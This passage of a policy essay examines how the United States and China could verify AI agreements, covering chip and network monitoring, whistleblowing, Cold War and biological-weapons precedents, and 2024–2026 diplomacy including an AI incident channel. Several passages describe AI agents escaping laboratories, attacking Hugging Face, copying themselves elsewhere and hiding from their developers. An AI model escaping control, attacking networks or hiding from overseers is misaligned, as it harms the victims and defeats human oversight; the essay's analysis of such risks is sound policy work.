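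A government that cheats will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports about known data centres but only 30% of hidden data centres, a government that knows this will hide a data centre, and has about a 30% chance of being caught.

There are several technical ways to check the first three claims, and the most direct is to have the chips record their own work. Security features in a chip could make it run only approved control software and sign a record of which code and data produced a model. Inspectors could test these records on a protected system that shows them the result but not the model. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to test a model confidentially.

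Using chips to verify limits is much harder between enemies. China would have to trust that American chips were not being used to spy on it, and the United States would have to trust that Chinese chips reported accurately. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, sometimes with very little money. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

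Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these difficulties, because both countries can examine a simple device before anyone installs it. One proposal is to tap the network that connects the chips. The tap makes a short mathematical fingerprint of the data passing through. The fingerprint reveals nothing by itself, but it would no longer match the data if anyone altered them. Inspectors later choose some periods at random, and the laboratory sends the data for those periods to a small data centre that both countries have checked and guard together. The centre checks the data against the fingerprints and repeats the calculations.

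If a laboratory has falsified 1% of its records, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. This sampling works only if the tap captures all the traffic between chips. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre to tap every connection.

Inspectors could also measure how much electricity the chips use and check whether the declared work explains it. Power meters are simple and reveal few secrets, but they are imprecise. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. An unexplained 5% would be 100,000 chips, enough to complete the 5 × 10²⁶ run in less than five months, so a country with this much compute could hide the training of a frontier model within the margin of error.

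Power readings may be enough to verify a simpler rule, because they may make it possible to distinguish training from everyday use. Baker and colleagues cite Scher and Thiergart (2024) on the value of this distinction. That paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, studies checks for three example goals, focusing on agreements between countries and projects that involve states. A pause that banned all large training runs but let companies keep answering customers' questions might need little more than power readings. A rule that allowed some kinds of training and forbade others would need much finer evidence.

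### People who know about the project

Interviews and whistleblowing need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think governments could use them sooner than any other method. Inspectors would regularly meet a laboratory's staff in private, so that anyone could report a violation safely. They could also compare several people's accounts for contradictions. A secret frontier project would probably involve hundreds of people, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models.

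Suppose each person has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year. With 300 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. With 30 people, it is about 14%. The number of people needed may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, and a government would choose them for their loyalty.

The assumed 0.5% could be far too high for an authoritarian state. A Chinese engineer who reported a military project to foreign inspectors would risk an espionage charge, which can carry the death penalty, and might fear for relatives. The inspectors could offer money and asylum, but Beijing would first have to agree to private meetings. An engineer could defect without Beijing's agreement, but would have to get out of the country.

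### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 87.5%. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence all depend largely on people talking, so one effective security service could weaken all three at once.

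States will probably be able to evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Baker and colleagues base their analysis on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and nobody has yet tested a complete system against a determined state. As of early 2025, they found little funding for the work. The best-known hardware proposal received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million had been announced for related research in 2025. By comparison, the larger run's 146,000 chips would cost more than $4 billion.

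Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the timetable. They think engineers might design and install separate monitoring hardware after as little as several months of concentrated effort, while new security features in chips would take years to spread. Baker and colleagues expect close monitoring to need millions of devices, so a few months seems very optimistic for a whole country. The Oxford team also gives a more cautious overall assessment, which varies with the kind of agreement.

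| What the agreement covers | Could countries verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating the work done in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

Limits could be verified at data centres, but only if governments want verification enough to pay for the equipment and admit inspectors. This is a judgement about what governments could build, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely they are to build it.

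### Why military software is harder

An inspector can count missiles but not copies of a program. Suppose the United States and China agree that a human must approve every strike. An American inspector visits a Chinese command post and watches an officer press a button before each simulated launch. After she leaves, a technician can change one setting so that the software no longer waits for the button. The servers look the same, and the technician can reverse the change before the next visit.

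Limits on compute don't help much with narrow military systems either. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, and acknowledge that smaller systems may often be enough for narrow military tasks. CSET's 2022 study *Silicon Twist* identified only 97 AI chips in sales to the Chinese military, and found that probably none needed an export licence under the rules of the time. Those are only the sales that researchers could find, but even 97 chips can run many copies of a program that recognises ships.

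Closer inspection would make cheating harder but could reveal military secrets. To confirm that a targeting program obeys a rule, an inspector may need to see its code, the data it learned from and the sensors it uses. An enemy with the same information could work out which ships the program fails to recognise, or paint a decoy that it mistakes for a missile launcher. Even a country that follows the rules therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse an inspection, and a country that is cheating can give the same reason.

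Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off. They suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. An army might also put its chips in sealed containers that inspectors check before it moves them to a secret location. Monitoring equipment inside could later prove that the chips had been used within the rules. This might work for a large model that an army runs in a data centre. It would be much less useful for software in thousands of drones, which fly away, crash and need updates during a war.

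Some military promises therefore can't be verified very well. They may still be worth making if each side already has a reason to keep them. A commander who fears that faulty software will start a war has such a reason to keep a human in control. But if he comes to believe that waiting for a human to decide will lose him a battle, a promise nobody can check will give him little reason to wait.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

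The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that nobody could verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons, but it created no inspectorate. Soon after joining, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines while its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. It eventually employed some 30,000 people.

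In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons, found the official explanation plausible after hearing it from Soviet doctors. He was able to investigate in the city in 1992, and he and his colleagues found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

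Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Pasechnik was the first senior defector, about 15 years after Biopreparat was founded. With 30,000 staff, that is roughly one such defection per 450,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 300 people would have less than a 0.1% chance of a senior defection in a year. This comparison is crude, because Biopreparat was smaller at first, many of its workers knew only their own part and few Soviet citizens could travel. But it is a strong reason not to assume that a large secret programme will soon be exposed.

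The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but this did not persuade the Soviet Union to do the same. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were lying. Without inspections, each government had to guess what the other was doing, and Soviet officials wrongly guessed that the United States still had a weapons programme.

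### Nuclear arms control

Nuclear arms control went better, partly because inspectors had objects to count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they measured shipments leaving the plant and X-rayed some of them. Inspectors could use the X-rays to distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without learning how its guidance system worked.

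Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites nuclear verification as a reason to believe the two countries can check limits on AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, makes the comparison one IAEA method at a time. Several methods have obvious counterparts in AI, such as chip registers in place of uranium registers, and tamper-evident cameras in data centres.

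Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings on the same site that inspectors had no right to enter. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agreement that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would have the weakness that Iraq exploited.

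Nuclear inspectors have a further advantage over anyone checking AI, because enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that they can wipe from a wall and identify years later. A chip that trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that forecast the weather, and the operator can erase its memory in seconds. Unless someone recorded the work at the time, an inspector may have no physical evidence to find.

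A frontier training run is still closer to the nuclear case, because it requires a scarce material that only a few factories can produce. Military software is closer to the biological case, because small teams can write it on equipment that also has innocent uses. Inspectors would also have much less time with AI than with either kind of weapon. Biopreparat ran for about 15 years before a senior member defected, while the follower in Gan's scenario catches up with a paused leader in 12 months.

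## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An American official said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these measures limits how powerful a system either country may build or lets inspectors into laboratories.

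### The talks under President Biden

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. According to the two sides' separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

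Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced that both leaders had affirmed this principle and the need for prudence in developing military AI, as the Slovak newspaper Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* reports. China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, which remains the only specific limit on military AI that appears in both governments' own accounts.

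The promise required little of either country. The United States had already made it publicly in 2022, alongside Britain and France, and there was no sign that China planned to let a machine launch its missiles. The promise also covers only the final decision, not the software that informs it, which is the gap Qi pointed out.

### The summits of 2026

AI returned to the agenda slowly under Trump. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi suggested AI as a subject for cooperation, along with others such as telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reported that it was unclear how the White House had responded. It also noted that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about the terms.

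After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments described the results differently. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm exports but does not mention AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and concluded that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

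Bessent had also spoken of talks on AI guardrails, so the American silence probably didn't mean that Washington disputed the Chinese account. But his description of the talks would worry Beijing. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted the two countries would be talking if China were ahead, and said the United States would put in its own best practices and values and "roll those out to the world".

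The United States and China held talks on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold further talks. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

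China's Foreign Ministry announced the same dialogue and channel, so the September agreement is more firmly established than anything from the other two summits. The accounts differed mainly over Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work received less attention than the AI channel but may do more to prevent a war.

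In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what he expected from the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". Such an exchange would not oblige either country to test anything.

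### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways, according to The Straits Times, saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

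These are very different promises. If a Chinese admiral orders an attack on a fleet and his drones then choose which ships to hit without human approval, the attack is consistent with Bessent's narrower wording because a human launched the operation. It breaks the broader promise because software made a military decision with no human involved. Both armed forces are developing autonomous drones, so the narrower promise would be much easier for them to keep.

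The Chinese account does not show which version is right. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) says that, on AI, Xinhua reported only Xi's usual call to keep it under human control, which could refer to either chatbots or missiles. The White House had not yet published its own account when the Chinese one came out, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good.

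The evidence for the understanding therefore comes mostly from one interview. Bessent took part in the talks and had no obvious reason to invent an agreement, and Xi may well have agreed in conversation. But American officials have claimed Chinese agreement before without Chinese confirmation. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found that Chinese statements did not affirm two claims in the May fact sheet about Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons. Beijing has not published its own version, so Chinese officers have no text they could be accused of violating.

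On the same day, Trump and Xi agreed to a declaration with Vladimir Putin. Its four points, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), include a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI. The three governments could still choose to discuss AI in early-warning systems at those talks. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

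### How the incident channel could work

The governments have announced the incident channel without explaining how it will work. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

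Paul Triolo, a technology consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA he thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, who also spoke to VOA, expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as his example of the hospitals.

The two thresholds would produce very different numbers of alerts. Triolo's would cover the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps many of the dozens of incidents that METR has documented at American companies. Staff who received warnings every week might stop treating them as urgent. Chan's threshold would avoid this, but a warning might come only after the hospital had shut down. One compromise would be to send a short notice whenever an agent is loose on foreign networks and reserve urgent calls for danger to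 life or essential services.

Governments can only share information about AI incidents they know of. Triolo says both countries would first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents at home. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Since November 2025, China has required operators of important networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour. Neither rule applies to the armed forces, and California's would often be too slow to help with an AI agent that can break into another company in a day.

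Even a strict reporting rule would not have produced a quick warning about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face announced it to work out that its own agents were responsible. The channel therefore needs to let each government ask about incidents as well as report its own. An American official should be able to send Beijing the internet addresses that an attack is coming from and ask whether a Chinese laboratory has lost control of an AI system.

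The government that receives a warning must then decide whether to believe it, because a state that had attacked on purpose might also claim an accident. Suppose American officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect China to send a message after 80% of accidents and to send a false one after 40% of attacks. A message then raises the chance of an accident to:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = about 67%

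An attacker would rarely warn its victim before the victim had noticed anything, because it would lose the advantage of surprise. If attackers did so in only 5% of attacks, a warning that early would raise the probability that the incident was an accident to about 94%. These figures are invented, but they show why a fast warning is easier to believe as well as more useful.

A hotline also helps only if officials answer it. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in 2001, American diplomats could not reach senior Chinese officials for hours. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Hotlines are meant for crises like these, and neither failure was technical. Chinese officials often avoid speaking to foreigners before the leadership has decided what to say.

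Triolo would give the job to dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Engineers could exchange routine warnings without waiting for a political decision. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or other equally critical infrastructure. The staff would therefore need a direct line to the military, which neither government has promised. The Treasury is an odd place to begin on the American side, although Bessent told Congress that he is the person who "manages the relationship with China on AI", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

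Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful when tensions are high, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Protecting that information is hardest for a military laboratory, because a warning that one of its agents has escaped reveals that the agent exists. The PLA might prefer to say nothing and hope to recapture the agent.

Nuclear agreements differ on whether countries must report accidents with their weapons. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate one of their nuclear weapons and start a war. The convention that governments wrote after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 requires a country to report a civil nuclear accident if the radiation might cross a border, but lets it choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A channel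 for reporting AI incidents would include the PLA's and the Pentagon's projects if it were modelled on the 1971 agreement, but could leave them out if it were modelled on the Chernobyl convention.

### Declarations with other countries

Governments have also tried to agree on military AI in larger groups, with less success over time. The main forum is a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on matters such as testing, training and human responsibility for weapons, but neither the United States nor China did.

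The United States also launched its own declaration in 2023, which more than 50 countries have joined but China has not. Signatories commit to being able to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. If the PLA made and kept the same commitment, the risk of losing control of a military agent would fall more directly than through anything the United States and China have agreed with each other. However, the declaration is not binding, and the ability to switch off a system helps little once an agent has copied itself elsewhere.

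A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. It works by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty. China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. To count, a weapon must, among other things, be lethal, work without any human involvement from start to finish and be impossible to stop once launched. A drone that hunts for ships by itself but has an off switch would fall outside the definition. The United States has opposed a new treaty. In late 2025, more than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, while the United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained.

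These efforts concern weapons and the people who command them, so even if the Geneva talks fully succeeded, both countries could still train any frontier model they liked.

### Which dangers the measures address

The measures Washington and Beijing have discussed focus most on crises that escalate by mistake and barely address deliberate attacks.

| Measure | Loss of control | Deliberate attack | Crisis by mistake | Competition | Would anyone notice a breach? |
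|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches (2024) | No | No | Partly | No | Almost certainly not |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Limits the damage | Only by third parties | Yes, if believed | No | Only if the victim traces the incident |
| Faster work on military crisis communications (September 2026) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if calls go unanswered |
| Exchange of testing practice (November 2026) | A little, if laboratories adopt it | No | A little | A little | There is no promise to break |
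| Humans in major military decisions (November 2026, by Bessent's account) | Very little | No | Partly | Very little | Almost certainly not |

If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, American companies could learn from a warning how the agent behaves and which addresses to block. A warning might have helped against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. It would help much less against a system that could hide from its own developers, because they would have nothing to report. Better testing, if the PLA adopted it, could catch such a system earlier.

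If China kept an AI agent's escape secret, other countries might not find out. Sweden exposed the Chernobyl accident because workers at one of its nuclear plants detected the fallout. An agent that reached an American network might also leave traces, but its victims could mistake the intrusion for ordinary cybercrime.

Sisson counts deliberate attacks with AI among the incidents the channel might cover. That makes sense for an attack by a terrorist group using a published model, since both governments would want to stop it. But a government won't warn its rival about its own attack, and neither country has promised not to use AI against the other's hospitals or power grid.

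The two countries have made a similar promise before. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would support hackers who stole trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a time, although the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The result was disappointing, but victims could at least find evidence of violations. A promise to keep AI agents out of civilian hospitals would probably be easier to check than a promise about who makes decisions inside a command post.

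The measures are much better suited to a naval crisis near Taiwan. If American software indicated that Chinese ships were about to fire, an admiral with a working line to the Chinese side could ask whether they were, and a rule that a human must approve an attack would give him a reason to check. But he might again have too little time, and neither government has said how long the human should have to decide or what information he should be able to see.

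None of the measures makes either country slow its AI development. An incident channel might ease the rivalry slightly by correcting false rumours about the other side losing control of AI systems. It might also intensify the rivalry if one government learned from an alert that its rival had a much more capable agent than it had thought.

### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. As long as China believes it can catch up, neither country has much reason to accept limits. He still sees some value in talks, which could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis of the Beijing summit by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think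 tank, similarly expected later meetings to manage tensions rather than resolve the main disputes.

Trump has ruled out many possible further agreements. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed and would not allow any form of "globalist" regulation, or anything else that might control or hold back AI, Interfax-Ukraine reports. He also said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful handling. Those remarks are compatible with a warning system between the two governments, but not with a treaty that limited training runs and sent inspectors to check them.

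Supporters of the modest approach think both governments need a starting point. Sisson says even a small agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick, who studied Chinese writing on military AI, says the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about risks in which each country explains what it fears and what it can do at home. Scher and colleagues, who want a far stricter treaty, also proposed beginning with hotlines.

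The Cold War gives some support to the view that small agreements can lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, agreed to report nuclear accidents in 1971, limited some of their missiles in 1972 and agreed to let each other inspect their bases in 1987. But getting from the hotline to inspections took 24 years, and the sequence doesn't show that one led to the other. Both governments had also come to see limits on their weapons as in their own interest, whereas Trump does not see limits on AI that way.

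US–China talks have a worse record. The Geneva meeting on AI was not followed by another for more than two years. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and it stopped talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing tends to treat dialogue as a favour it can withdraw, which is a serious problem for a channel meant for emergencies.

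Putting the AI dialogue under the trade negotiators may make it more durable. Scholars at Fudan University see an advantage because the trade teams meet often and already have a stable channel. The dialogue went ahead in September 2026, days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, and the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. But a trade war could now interrupt the AI talks as well. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and Mint reports that the September extension added only two months.

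The two governments could make the existing measures much more useful without agreeing to new limits on AI. They could name the people who will answer messages on the channel, publish a common threshold for using it and test it every month. Washington and Moscow tested their hotline every hour. Beijing could also publish its wording of what Xi accepted in Shenzhen about military decisions. The hardest step would be to cover the armed forces' systems, as the 1971 agreement did.
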